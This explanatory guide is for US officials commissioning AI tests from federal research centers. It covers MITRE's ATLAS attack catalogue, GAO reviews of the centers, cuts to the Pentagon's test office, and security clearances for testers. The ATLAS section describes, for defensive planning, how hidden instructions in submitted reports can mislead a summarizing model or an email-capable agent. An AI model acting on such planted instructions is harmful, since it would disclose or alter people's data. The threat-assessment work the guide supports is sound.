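Even a much harder ALUE would cover only part of what the FAA has to establish before it uses AI in operations. In October 2026, 25 Democratic lawmakers urged the agency to pause SMART, an AI-based tool for managing air traffic that it was evaluating around Washington, D.C. *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say* (Daleo, 2026) reports their complaints that the agency had disclosed too little about its safety testing and had left controllers out of the design and testing. A language benchmark cannot settle either complaint, and the FAA would need to test the whole system with controllers using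 it.

### ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI

The FAA office also has to consider people who might want the summarizing program to fail. Anyone who can file a report can give the model text written to mislead it. An office with no experience of such attacks could easily overlook this risk.

MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue for finding such gaps. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. ATLAS's main table groups attacks by *tactic*, the attacker's goal at that stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each tactic has a list of *techniques*, the methods an attacker might use. Separate entries cover defenses, called *mitigations*, and *case studies*, which go through an incident or a research demonstration step by step.

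An entry usually begins when a company, researcher or member of the public submits a technique, defense or case study, which MITRE works with contributors to develop. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the catalogue's data has included a rating of the strength of evidence for each technique since September 2025. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have shown that it works in a laboratory, "demonstrated" if somebody has used it in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE later added a filter to the website that lets users sort techniques by this rating.

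An office with a small budget could use the rating to start with the attacks that have already happened. Ignoring the rest would be a mistake, because a technique that only researchers have used may become common soon after somebody publishes a tool for it.

For the pilot-report program, an assessment with ATLAS might go like this:

1. The team draws the system: where reports come from, what the model can read, and what the program can do with its output.
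2. It goes through the tactics and picks the techniques that fit. Hidden instructions in a report would fit. Tampering with training data would matter only if somebody retrains the model.
3. It estimates the likelihood and harm of each attack for this particular system.
4. It tests the most serious ones, adds defenses and tests again.
5. It records the results, including the techniques it left out and why, as evidence for the assurance case.

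ATLAS records whether an attack has worked somewhere, but in the third step the team has to judge what that attack would do to its own system. MITRE's assurance process includes a method for rating risks, so it complements ATLAS fairly well.

Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment by a software consultancy, argues that without a shared vocabulary, teams overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But using a catalogue can also become a checkbox exercise. A vendor might report that it has "covered" 80 techniques after testing each of them once, with one wording. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has found a similar problem with ATT&CK, where a high count of covered techniques can hide gaps in defenses. An official should ask how many variations of each attack the vendor tried and how many succeeded.

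### What MITRE added for AI agents

ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. Two months later it had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Much of the new material concerns AI agents.

In 2025, Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE on entries about agents, and it contributed more to the first update of 2026. The basic problem is that an agent reads outside material and also has permission to act. If the pilot-report program only writes summaries, a misleading report can produce a bad summary, but the same report might cause an agent that can also send email and change records to disclose or alter other people's data.

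*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's February 2026 investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The team matched the steps of each incident to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed their order, and then looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. This is a better use of the catalogue than counting entries, because a defense at a step that several attacks share can stop all of them. For an agency's agent, one such defense might be requiring a person to approve every outgoing message.

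MITRE's industry project on AI security finished a phase of work with the April 2026 updates. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 defenses and more than 20 case studies. The project began in 2024, so these totals may include additions from before 2026. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases and began publishing rapid reports on major incidents. MITRE wrote guidance and code for imitating an attack on an organization's chatbot, but in May it was still planning to release the code publicly.

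Monthly updates suit a fast-moving subject but cause a small problem for contracts. If an office requires a test "against ATLAS", the list may change several times before the test ends. The contract should specify a version and who decides whether to add later entries.

Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 contributors, all of them companies, including banks, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Booz Allen Hamilton. It makes sense to involve these firms because they see many real attacks. But several sell security products or services, and companies may favor reporting threats that their own products or services address. Civilian agencies have systems that few banks have, such as those that decide benefit claims. An agency that finds a new kind of attack on one of these systems could improve the catalogue by submitting it.

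### Policy advice and the problem of showing influence

FFRDC operators also advise the government on AI policy. MITRE answers public requests for comment, as companies and advocacy groups do. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which the Institute for Defense Analyses runs for the National Science Foundation, advises more directly because its main job is to provide analysis to the White House science office.

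The influence of MITRE's work on sharing AI incident reports is hard to trace. In October 2024 MITRE opened a scheme, connected to ATLAS, for organizations to exchange anonymized accounts of attacks on their AI systems. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among critical infrastructure operators.

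The two ideas are clearly similar and MITRE's came first, but that is not enough to show that one led to the other. Banks and other industries have run information-sharing centers since the late 1990s, so officials could have applied a familiar idea to AI without MITRE's help. The White House had also received more than 10,000 public comments before it wrote the plan. Better evidence would be a citation, a draft that changed after officials received MITRE's advice, or wording that appears in both documents and nowhere else.

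Officials should be careful with claims of influence in a center's annual report. They should be just as careful about concluding that advice had no effect, since much of it reaches agencies in meetings and unpublished papers. An agency that pays for policy advice can keep a simple record of what the center recommended, what the agency decided and why. The record takes little work to keep as decisions are made, but is almost impossible to reconstruct later.

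Policy advice, like a recommendation for more testing, can bring a center more work. If MITRE favors a new federal requirement for incident reporting, for example, an agency should get a second opinion from someone who would not receive the resulting work.

### The NIST centers, the sandbox and in-house testing

In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers with MITRE, one for AI in manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST expected the centers to develop and evaluate AI tools, including agents, and to speed up adoption of the tools. At the average FFRDC cost per person, $20 million would pay for about 48 people for one year. The program is large for NIST, at twice CAISI's yearly budget.

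A center that must encourage factories to adopt AI may be reluctant to publish a test showing that a tool does not work. NIST could reduce this problem by setting the pass criteria before each test and having its own staff review the failures. An official who wants to rely on either center should ask for completed evaluations and the data behind them, since the announcement shows only what NIST intended to buy.

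MITRE announced the Federal AI Sandbox in May 2024 as a computing system built on Nvidia hardware, which agencies could use through their existing contracts with MITRE's FFRDCs to train and try out AI models. The sandbox could save months for an agency without suitable computers, but the agency would still have to supply data, people who can design a test, and a definition of success. The announced processing speed is a poor measure of what the sandbox has delivered. Before planning a project around it, an office should find out how long the wait is, what the computing time costs and which kinds of sensitive data the system may hold.

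NIST does some testing itself. In its long-running evaluations of face recognition, it runs developers' software on images the developers never see, much as it ran TrojAI's detectors on secret models. This works well when many vendors sell products that do the same job, because NIST can reuse one protected dataset and compare the results directly. Testing in-house also avoids the conflicts of interest that an outside tester may have.

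The FAA office's summarizing program fits less well, because few other agencies need to summarize pilots' reports. MITRE's aviation center knows the subject and already has the software, so it could reasonably design the test. The office could still keep the private reports and reference summaries on its own computers and run the final scoring there, as NIST does.

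## Checking the quality and independence of the work

When the testing ends, the official receives a report and has to judge it directly to decide how far to rely on it. A center's good standing with its sponsor is weak evidence that any one report is reliable, because sponsors judge centers mostly by asking customers whether they were satisfied.

### Six questions to ask of a report

The examples below again concern the Army office's vehicle-spotting program.

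1. *What decision does the report serve?* Before reading, write the decision in one sentence, such as "issue version 3 to two brigades this summer". A finding that the program is "promising" may justify more research, but it does not support that decision.
2. *What access did the testers have?* They may have had the model, its training data and its error logs, or only the vendor's demonstration website. Testers who never saw the training data cannot rule out that it contained the test footage.
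3. *How many trials did they run, and under which conditions?* If there were no failures, divide three by the number of independent trials. The result is roughly the highest failure rate that the test leaves open, at 95% confidence. For example, 60 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 5%.
4. *What did they leave untested?* List the conditions in which soldiers will use the program and cross off those the test covered. If night flights remain on the list, the report gives no grounds for confidence at night.
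5. *Who reviewed the report?* The best reviewer works outside the team and has seen the data. A colleague down the hall can catch arithmetic mistakes but depends on the same customer.
6. *Could the sponsor or the customer change the conclusions?* Ask for the first draft and the comments on it. Corrections of fact are normal, but somebody should explain why a failure rate changed or a paragraph disappeared.

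A report can do badly on one question and still be useful. Twenty trials may be enough to decide whether to continue a research project. If nobody outside the team has reviewed the work, the office can pay another organization to rerun the scoring, which might take only a few days. Making up for missing trials is much harder, especially if the vendor has since replaced the model.

Testers' access should match the claim they are checking, and more access is not always better. GAO reviewed a pilot program that gave defense centers easier access to sensitive data. Centers that had completed projects reported that the data made their analyses more robust, although they had an interest in keeping the access. Of the 33 projects GAO listed, 11 left the pilot because the researchers found they did not need the data they had requested.

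### The questions applied to a Los Alamos study

Los Alamos published its biology study of OpenAI's o1 model in enough detail to try the questions on it.

| Question | What a reader can establish | What a reader still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The study asked whether o1 helped beginners with one laboratory task. | Whether a current model is safe to release |
| Access | OpenAI supplied the model and information about how it works. | Whether a version with fewer safeguards would have helped more |
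| Trials | Three of five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, and one of five without it. | The true success rates |
| Gaps | Staff helped people who got stuck, and everyone did the same task. | How beginners would do alone, or on a harder task |
| Review | The laboratory's human-subjects board reviewed the experiment. | Whether an outside statistician checked the results |
| Influence | The laboratory designed the study and paid for it. | Whether OpenAI or the Energy Department asked for changes to the draft |

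With only five people in each group, the true success rates are very uncertain. At 95% confidence, three successes in five are compatible with a rate from 15% to 95%, and one in five with a rate from under 1% to 72%.

Adding up a report's own figures is also useful, and here it shows that the paper's count of second-attempt successes is inconsistent. The mistake may be trivial, but in a group of five it changes the success rate from 40% to 60%.

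The laboratory has other ties to OpenAI, so it matters whether the company influenced the study. The result was unwelcome to OpenAI, which is mild evidence that the company did not control the conclusions. An official could reasonably use the study to plan a larger test, but should not use it to estimate the danger from any model.

### How the government grades the centers

A defense center's primary sponsor must assess it every year and review it more fully at least every five years. For GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022), auditors read the yearly assessments, five-year reviews and unclassified contract files of the ten defense centers and interviewed the officials responsible. Every sponsor measured performance at least once a year. The sponsors of nine centers surveyed the offices that had paid for the work, or did something similar, typically asking about responsiveness, schedule,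 technical quality and the working relationship. The sponsors of six centers told GAO that they struggled to measure the centers' effectiveness, partly because the work might have no visible effect for years.

The office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees all ten centers, but the department's policy did not require sponsors to send it their yearly assessments, so it was assured of performance information only with the five-year reviews. Gallo describes this as a lack of yearly access, which is slightly too strong because sponsors could share the information voluntarily. When the office asked for spending data on individual projects, some sponsors sent less detail than it wanted. The gap in information probably matters less for Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and MITRE's defense center, because their primary sponsor is part of the same office.

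The five-year reviews must also consider whether another organization could do the work. The Software Engineering Institute's sponsor asked 91 customers what alternatives they had looked for, and those who answered concluded that none was feasible. Customers who have already chosen a center are likely to say this. The Navy reviewed the Center for Naval Analyses in a better way, by hiring an outside firm, which started with 1,645 possible alternatives and examined 21 closely. All 21 could do the work in their own fields, but none had every skill the Navy wanted in one organization. That is a reason to keep the center, but one of the 21 might have been enough for an office that needs only a single AI test.

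GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) covers two Homeland Security centers, one run by MITRE and the other by RAND. Auditors examined 118 of the 732 task orders from about nine years and interviewed 17 program managers. They did not choose a representative sample, so the findings from those orders may not apply to the rest. They also obtained complete figures for the department's customer surveys:

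| Fiscal year | Responses for MITRE's center | Responses for RAND's center |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 34 of 46 (74%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| 2020 | 47 of 76 (62%) | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| 2021 | 35 of 42 (83%) | 18 of 31 (58%) |
| 2022 | 44 of 58 (76%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| 2023 (as of February 2024) | 23 of 50 (46%) | 25 of 54 (46%, though GAO prints 43%) |

Even if every response for MITRE's center in 2023 was favorable, the share of satisfied customers could be anywhere from 46% to 100%. Officials told GAO that they knew from experience why managers skipped the survey, but that does not show that the missing answers would have been similar to those received. The surveys were the only evidence of performance in the yearly assessments. Starting in fiscal year 2022, the department also stopped fully analyzing the written comments, so its assessments did not explain the low ratings.

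The projects that sponsors examine more closely may also be the most flattering ones. For Homeland Security's five-year reviews, each center supplies summaries of 12 to 14 projects that showcase its skills. Similarly, a 2015 Air Force review of a RAND center highlighted 28 of 207 projects, and an Air Force official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples. GAO recommended that Homeland Security also look at projects that disappointed their customers, perhaps by drawing some at random. An official choosing a center for an AI test could ask for its five most recent AI reports instead of letting the center pick which ones to send.

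GAO also warned that Homeland Security might pay for the same research twice. Five parts of the department have their own research budgets and did not have to report the projects they fund to the directorate that checks for overlap, so one could pay a center for an AI test that another had already bought.

The most favorable findings concern conflicts of interest. GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers had conflict policies that followed key parts of the department's rules. Auditors read the policies and interviewed the centers' representatives. The centers also described how they had handled particular cases. One RAND employee sold stock inherited during a project, and another left a project that overlapped with a spouse's commercial work.

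GAO's review is good evidence that the centers have procedures for handling conflicts of interest, but weaker evidence that the procedures catch every conflict, because GAO relied largely on documents and the centers' own accounts. It did not cover the conflict policies of MITRE's defense center, Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute. The policies deal mainly with outside interests, such as an employee's investments, and do little about a center's dependence on its sponsor.

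Gallo reports that since 2002 the Energy Department has moved away from approving its laboratories' individual activities and toward reviewing information that the laboratories collect about their own performance. In 2013, the National Academy of Public Administration advised caution because the quality of the laboratories' self-monitoring systems varied and the department needed to verify that they could find problems early. Three think tanks complained the same year that the department still approved too many routine decisions. Both criticisms may be right, since an agency can spend a lot of time on routine approvals and still miss weak research.

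The Defense Department and Homeland Security have been slow to act on GAO's recommendations. The Defense Department agreed in 2022 to require yearly performance information, but the new policy was still under review in June 2025, and GAO lists the recommendation as open. GAO also lists all eight Homeland Security recommendations as open, with updates through January 2026. That month, Homeland Security awarded a new contract for one of its centers that requires the contractor to point out redundant projects where possible. GAO did not accept this as a solution, because the check may miss some projects and the department still does not have to review them itself. The contract also relies on the center to report when its own proposed work is redundant.

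None of the three reviews assessed the quality of AI tests. GAO's 2026 review of ten Pentagon AI projects found gaps in plans for monitoring the systems, but the quality of a project's monitoring plan doesn't establish the quality of its tests.

### Dependence on one sponsor

A center that sells no products avoids the commercial conflicts that a company may have, but it still depends on the government offices that pay for its work. Suppose a center finds that the vehicle-spotting program misses a third of trucks in the rain. This is bad for the vendor, and also for the Army office if that office chose the program and promised to field it by spring. The same office decides whether to order more work from the center and fills in the yearly survey.

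One defense sponsor told GAO that a rating of three out of five or lower prompts a discussion about whether the center needs to take corrective action. That is sensible if the work was late or careless, but a customer may also give a low rating because it disliked the result, and the sponsor can't tell the reason from the score alone.

Long contracts and many customers partly protect a center's independence. The Aerospace Corporation's center, which advises the Air Force on space systems, had 201 defense projects in fiscal year 2021, so displeasing one customer would probably do it little harm. Displeasing its sponsor would be much riskier, because the sponsor approves all its work and recommends whether to renew its contract.

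Centers do sometimes deliver bad news. In 2013 a RAND center studied why weapons programs went over budget and found that the Defense Department needed to re-examine its own assumptions about cost, schedule and technical performance. Officials told GAO that the study contributed to changes in policy and training. But the overruns were already well known, and the department wanted an explanation. It is probably harder for a center to tell an office that its current project does not work.

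Cases in which a center softens a finding before anyone outside sees it are difficult to document because they may leave no public trace, so a lack of known cases would not establish that they are rare. An official who wants candid results can reduce the pressure to soften findings in advance. The task order could require the center to send its final report at the same time to the office that runs the program and to a test official who does not. The office could also agree on the pass criteria before testing, which would make it harder for anyone to reinterpret a failure later.

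The Pentagon has long had a stronger version of this arrangement. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, reports on whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. It does not develop the weapons, so it has less reason to want them to pass. For years it paid the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) for analysis, so IDA had a customer that wanted to know about failures.

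### The 2025 cut to the Pentagon's test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, roughly 80% of the office's annual cost of about $377 million.

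Accounts of the office's earlier size vary. Military Times reported 82 civilians at work before the order, while CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported 118. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, but a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a figure of 126, citing GAO. Some of the difference may come from vacancies and earlier reductions. In the GAO table, the total fell to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026, about half the May level.

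Hegseth also ended all contractor support by June 3, a week after the order. This removed 100 to 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The office had spent much of its money on contracts with IDA, MITRE, the defense contractor CACI and universities. Its director could ask for more money only after another 60 days.

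IDA lost all its tasks for the office. Its president, retired general Norton Schwartz, told employees that the loss affected the whole organization and that "we cannot sustain our current staffing levels". A spokesman told CBS News that IDA had decided to reduce its workforce but had not yet dismissed anyone. Whatever its reasons, the department showed other centers how quickly it could end a long-standing line of work.

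The order also caused a practical problem because IDA managed the office's raw test data. The office's staff told GAO that they had no access to the data for about two months, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. IDA seems to have resumed at least some of its role, since GAO's June 2026 report describes it as providing analytical support to the office. GAO suggested considering a data repository run by the department itself. Any agency that hires a center to test AI can avoid losing access by keeping its own copy of the test data, the results and the scoring code.

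For that report, auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order and interviewed officials. The number of programs that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though staffing was only one of several factors. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programs. GAO concluded that the workforce cuts raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO was judging risk, not counting faulty weapons, but its conclusion is plausible because some of the remaining staff had to cover types of warfare in which they had no expertise.

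Robert Behler, who led the office during President Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do the work the law requires. Republican Senator Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cut would effectively reverse a policy set by Congress. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress then required the department to request enough money for the office's duties and for support from FFRDCs. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department was not meeting this requirement and had still not justified the cut. The department may be right that some of the work was redundant, but outsiders can't judge that unless it publishes its analysis.

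It is hard to tell how much AI testing the cut stopped, because CBS News could not determine which IDA projects had ended and GAO's staffing table has no category for AI. The number of positions in cyber testing, probably the closest category, fell from ten to five and then recovered to nine. The office also has fewer people to extend its 2024 AI test manual to generative models.

The office has also become less open. By July 31, 2026, it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Readers now need a special card to read them, and the stated reason was concern that adversaries could use AI to exploit the data, according to 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The concern has some basis, because a language model can quickly search years of reports for recurring weaknesses. But the office wrote these versions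 for the public, and POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has posted an archive of them, so the removal probably hinders ordinary readers more than foreign intelligence services.

An Army office should not count on the Pentagon's test office to check its vehicle-spotting program. Even before the cut, the test office's list had fewer than 270 programs, and a small software purchase would probably not have been among them. The Army office can ask the Army's own testers or a second center to review the report, but before it signs the task order, it should set aside money for the review and confirm that the reviewers have the staff to do it.

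## Staffing the work with cleared engineers

A center can take on a test only if it has engineers free to do it. For much defense work, they must also be *cleared*, meaning the government has approved their access to classified information. A new hire can wait most of a year for that approval, so the Army office should ask who will test its vehicle-spotting program before it agrees to a schedule.

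### Who the employers want

Job postings give a fair idea of who does this work. This sample covers eight employers: MITRE, APL, the Software Engineering Institute, Lincoln Laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge, and two large contractors, Booz Allen and GDIT. The postings with a known date were online between April and September 2026. Others are undated, and some have probably closed. The sample is too small and haphazard to estimate average pay, but it shows what employers ask for.

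Test engineers decide how to measure a system and then run the tests. An AI assurance engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory writes test cases and success criteria for generative models and agents, looks for weaknesses, and explains the results to government sponsors. Applicants need Python and some knowledge of testing and of attacks on AI. The job posting lists no minimum years of experience, which probably explains its very wide pay range.

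Some testers specialize in attacks. MITRE wants an engineer to find weaknesses in national security systems using its ATLAS catalogue. Booz Allen's *AI Security Engineer* (2026) describes a job running red-team exercises for government and private clients. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Security Software Engineer* (2026) describes a job at the Software Engineering Institute that involves more software development. It requires eight years of experience with a bachelor's degree, while MITRE typically asks for two. An "AI security engineer" may therefore be close to a recent graduate or a veteran, so an official should ask for résumés.

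Machine learning researchers develop new methods, including new ways to test. Carnegie Mellon University's posting for a *Senior Machine Learning Research Scientist* covers designing evaluations, building prototypes and dealing with customers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's posting for a *Machine Learning Research Engineer* lists AI safety, robustness and interpretability among the possible subjects, and the laboratory asks for publications or software as proof of experience.

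Systems engineers make the model work with the rest of the equipment. GDIT's *Systems Engineer* would integrate AI at a site in Herndon, Virginia, for $187,000 to $253,000. A comparable lead engineer at MITRE would earn $146,400 to $219,600. An engineer with integration experience may not be able to analyze hazards, so an office that wants an assurance case should check that someone on the team has written one.

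Human-factors specialists study how people use a system. A senior specialist at MITRE would earn $129,200 to $193,800 for work that ranges from human-machine teaming to interface design. The job description emphasizes design, but if the Army office wants to know whether analysts trust its program too much, it needs someone who has run experiments with users.

Policy analysts help officials write AI strategies, rules and purchasing plans. Two MITRE postings, *AI Policy SME* (subject-matter expert) and *AI SME (Intelligence Center)* (2026), advertise jobs supporting the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Applicants must understand AI well enough to explain it to senior officials, but neither posting lists programming as a requirement.

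The table gives the terms of the jobs with the fullest descriptions. "SCI" stands for sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that the government restricts to people approved for that subject.

| Job | Degree and experience | Clearance | Location | Pay ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test engineer, APL | Bachelor's | Interim Secret by the start date, Top Secret later | Laurel, Maryland | 100–245 |
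| AI security engineer, MITRE | Bachelor's and 2 years | None at first; Top Secret/SCI with polygraph within a year | McLean, Virginia | 122–182 |
| AI security engineer, Booz Allen | Bachelor's and 5 years of Python | Top Secret/SCI with polygraph at hiring | Bethesda, Maryland | 99–225 |
| AI security software engineer, Software Engineering Institute | Bachelor's and 8 years, master's and 5, or PhD and 2 | Defense clearance after hiring | Pittsburgh or Arlington, Virginia | Not given |
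| Senior machine learning researcher, Software Engineering Institute | Bachelor's and 10 years, master's and 8, or PhD and 5 | Defense clearance after hiring | Pittsburgh or Arlington | Not given |
| Machine learning researcher, Livermore | Master's, or PhD for the higher grade | None | Livermore, California | 146–223 |
| AI policy expert, MITRE | Bachelor's and 10 years, master's and 8, or PhD and 5 | Top Secret/SCI with polygraph at hiring | Bethesda | 191–287 |

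The policy expert's high pay probably reflects the ten years of experience and the existing clearance more than the subject. Some job sites understate MITRE's pay by showing only the bottom half of the range. One listed the policy job at $191,200 to $239,000, although the upper figure is the midpoint of MITRE's range.

Most of these jobs require staff to work in an office because they cannot take classified work home. MITRE requires its security engineer to come in at least three days a week and its policy expert to come in all five.

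### Getting a clearance, step by step

The process for a Defense Department contractor, including an FFRDC, runs roughly as follows:

1. *Sponsorship.* People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An employer that the government has approved for classified work must put them forward for a job that needs access.
2. *Citizenship.* Apart from rare exceptions for limited access, applicants must be US citizens.
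3. *The form.* The applicant completes a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Gaps and mistakes cause delays.
4. *The investigation.* The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks the answers against records. For Top Secret, investigators also normally interview the applicant and people who know them.
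5. *The decision.* A separate group of officials, called adjudicators, weighs the findings against national guidelines. An old debt that the applicant has repaid may matter little, while lying about it may matter a great deal.
6. *Continuous vetting.* Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. A new arrest, for example, triggers an alert.

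Many AI security jobs require SCI access and a counterintelligence polygraph, which covers topics such as spying and unauthorized disclosure. Both are in addition to the Top Secret process and can add to the wait.

Contractors have complained that they know too little about how DCSA handles continuous vetting alerts. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported in September that the agency was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves them. A small test team could lose its only radar specialist while officials look into an alert, so it has good reason to want those figures.

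The Energy Department has its own clearances, called L and Q, because it protects Restricted Data, a legal category that includes the design of nuclear weapons. An L clearance is roughly equivalent to Secret and a Q to Top Secret, but a Q can give access to the most sensitive weapons data, which an ordinary Top Secret clearance does not. Holders of either kind of clearance may see only what their job requires.

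A clearance from one department can still help someone get a job with the other. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Senior Computer Scientist* (2026) accepts applicants with an active Q or Top Secret clearance. For another job, the laboratory offers to start the federal investigation once it has chosen a candidate. An Army office that hires a national laboratory should check early whether the Army will accept the testers' Q clearances for access to its networks and buildings.

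Some employers add their own conditions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Group Leader, Secure AI Research* (2026) lists random drug tests and possible random polygraphs. Livermore tests new outside hires for marijuana, even though it is legal under California law, because the laboratory is a contractor subject to federal law.

### How long it takes

The latest figures for defense contractors' employees are from around mid-2026 and come from ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site that reports on DCSA's public meetings with industry.

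| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

More than half of the wait for a clearance comes after the investigators finish. The agency's industry averages have covered only the fastest 90% of cases, so about one applicant in ten can expect to wait longer than anyone included in them.

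*How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) puts the wait for a clearance in the last quarter of 2025 at 156 days for Secret and 227 days for Top Secret, and waits have grown since then. Officials attributed a growing number of pending investigations to higher demand for first-time vetting since February.

Government announcements can make the clearance process look faster than it is because they often cover only the investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a progress report by the body that oversees vetting reform, reported the fastest investigations in over a decade, at 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret. The council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* also shows real progress, with DCSA cutting its pending cases by 56% during 2025, to about 117,000. But faster investigations help little if an engineer's file then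 waits four months for a decision.

The average also depends on whose cases it includes. For the last quarter of 2025, the government-wide average for Top Secret was 205 days, 22 fewer than for contractors' staff. The government-wide Secret figure is less certain, because Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruiter's blog, found that the council first reported 104 days for that quarter and later 92, without mentioning the change. A manager planning a start date should use the industry figures and ask which stages they cover.

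GAO has found that agencies missed their timeliness goals in nearly every phase of the clearance process, and that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance grew from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. A June 2026 Pentagon review of its research facilities also identified clearance backlogs and slow hiring as obstacles, according to Peck (2026) in *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds*.

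Waits for Energy Department clearances are harder to estimate. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* reports that the department's Top Secret cases took longer than its Secret ones and that periodic reinvestigations took longest. Those figures are from early 2025, so an official should ask the laboratory about its current wait times.

### What a new hire does in the meantime

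An uncleared engineer can do only unclassified work, which on a test team might include writing scoring software, building attacks on public image datasets or preparing an experiment with users. APL avoids part of the wait for a full clearance by asking for an interim Secret clearance by the start date. An interim clearance gives temporary access after early checks while the full investigation continues, but the government can refuse or withdraw it.

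MITRE gives its new security engineer a year to get a Top Secret/SCI clearance with a polygraph. If the basic Top Secret process starts on the first day and takes 243 days, about four months remain for the SCI approval and the polygraph. That is feasible, but one slow stage could leave no time to spare.

The wait is expensive if the employer has no unclassified work for the new hire. At the $152,000 midpoint of MITRE's range, 243 days of salary come to about $101,000. This may be why Booz Allen's posting requires a clearance at hiring, since a contractor usually needs new employees to start billing clients quickly. An FFRDC with a lot of unclassified research can wait longer, but MITRE also turns away uncleared applicants for both of its intelligence policy jobs, citing its urgent need and the "lengthy clearance process".

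The Army office can reduce the problem by dividing the work. New staff could build and debug the test software with public aerial photographs, and cleared colleagues could run it on the classified footage. The office has to decide early which parts are classified, because a list of the conditions in which the program fails may be more sensitive than any single image.

### Jobs without a clearance, including for non-citizens

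Some national laboratory jobs in AI safety need no clearance. Two examples at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are a machine learning researcher and a postdoctoral researcher. The postdoctoral researcher, advertised in the laboratory's *Machine Learning* posting, would work on AI safety and security for $138,480 a year.

Both jobs are open to many non-citizens. Section 3112 of the 2025 defense authorization act generally bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from certain non-public areas of nuclear weapons facilities unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents. A French researcher, or a Chinese researcher with a green card, could qualify. Anyone assigned for more than 179 days in a calendar year must pass a background check. Staff cannot carry phones or fitness trackers in some buildings.

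These researchers can improve the methods that cleared testers use, but they cannot write or grade classified questions. Other jobs, such as MITRE's security job and the APL test job, lead to a clearance and therefore exclude non-citizens, even if the first months are unclassified.

A clearance does not always mean higher pay. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offers a machine learning developer who needs a Q clearance $146,340 to $222,564, the same range it offers the uncleared researcher.

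### Finding funded work

An engineer at a center has a permanent employer, but the customers often change. Each project has its own budget, and staff record which project they worked on so the center can charge the right customer. An engineer might spend Monday to Wednesday on the Army's vehicle-spotting program and Thursday on a Navy project. If no customer pays for Friday, the engineer must find another task or the center must pay for the day from its overhead or internal research money.

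Much of this falls to senior staff, according to the postings. The Software Engineering Institute expects its senior researcher to manage several priorities and propose new work. Oak Ridge's group leader must have a record of winning research funding from agencies and must make sure staff are "effectively utilized". A task leader at MITRE is responsible for carrying out the task and for "work shaping", which in practice means agreeing with the sponsor on what the task should be. MITRE's security engineer would work for both military and intelligence sponsors and look for needs they share.

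Moving between customers can make engineers better testers. Someone who has seen a Navy image classifier fail in fog will probably think to test the Army's program in fog. But it also means engineers may split their time, so four staff-years of labor could be four people working full time for a year or ten people working two days a week. The larger team brings more specialties, but it needs more coordination and may respond slowly when a test goes wrong. The official should ask for names, each person's share of time, and who will take over if another sponsor needs the lead engineer.

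The pressure on a center to please its customers also reaches individual engineers this way. A group leader can reduce it by promising an engineer other work regardless of the test results, but a small group with few customers may not be able to keep that promise.

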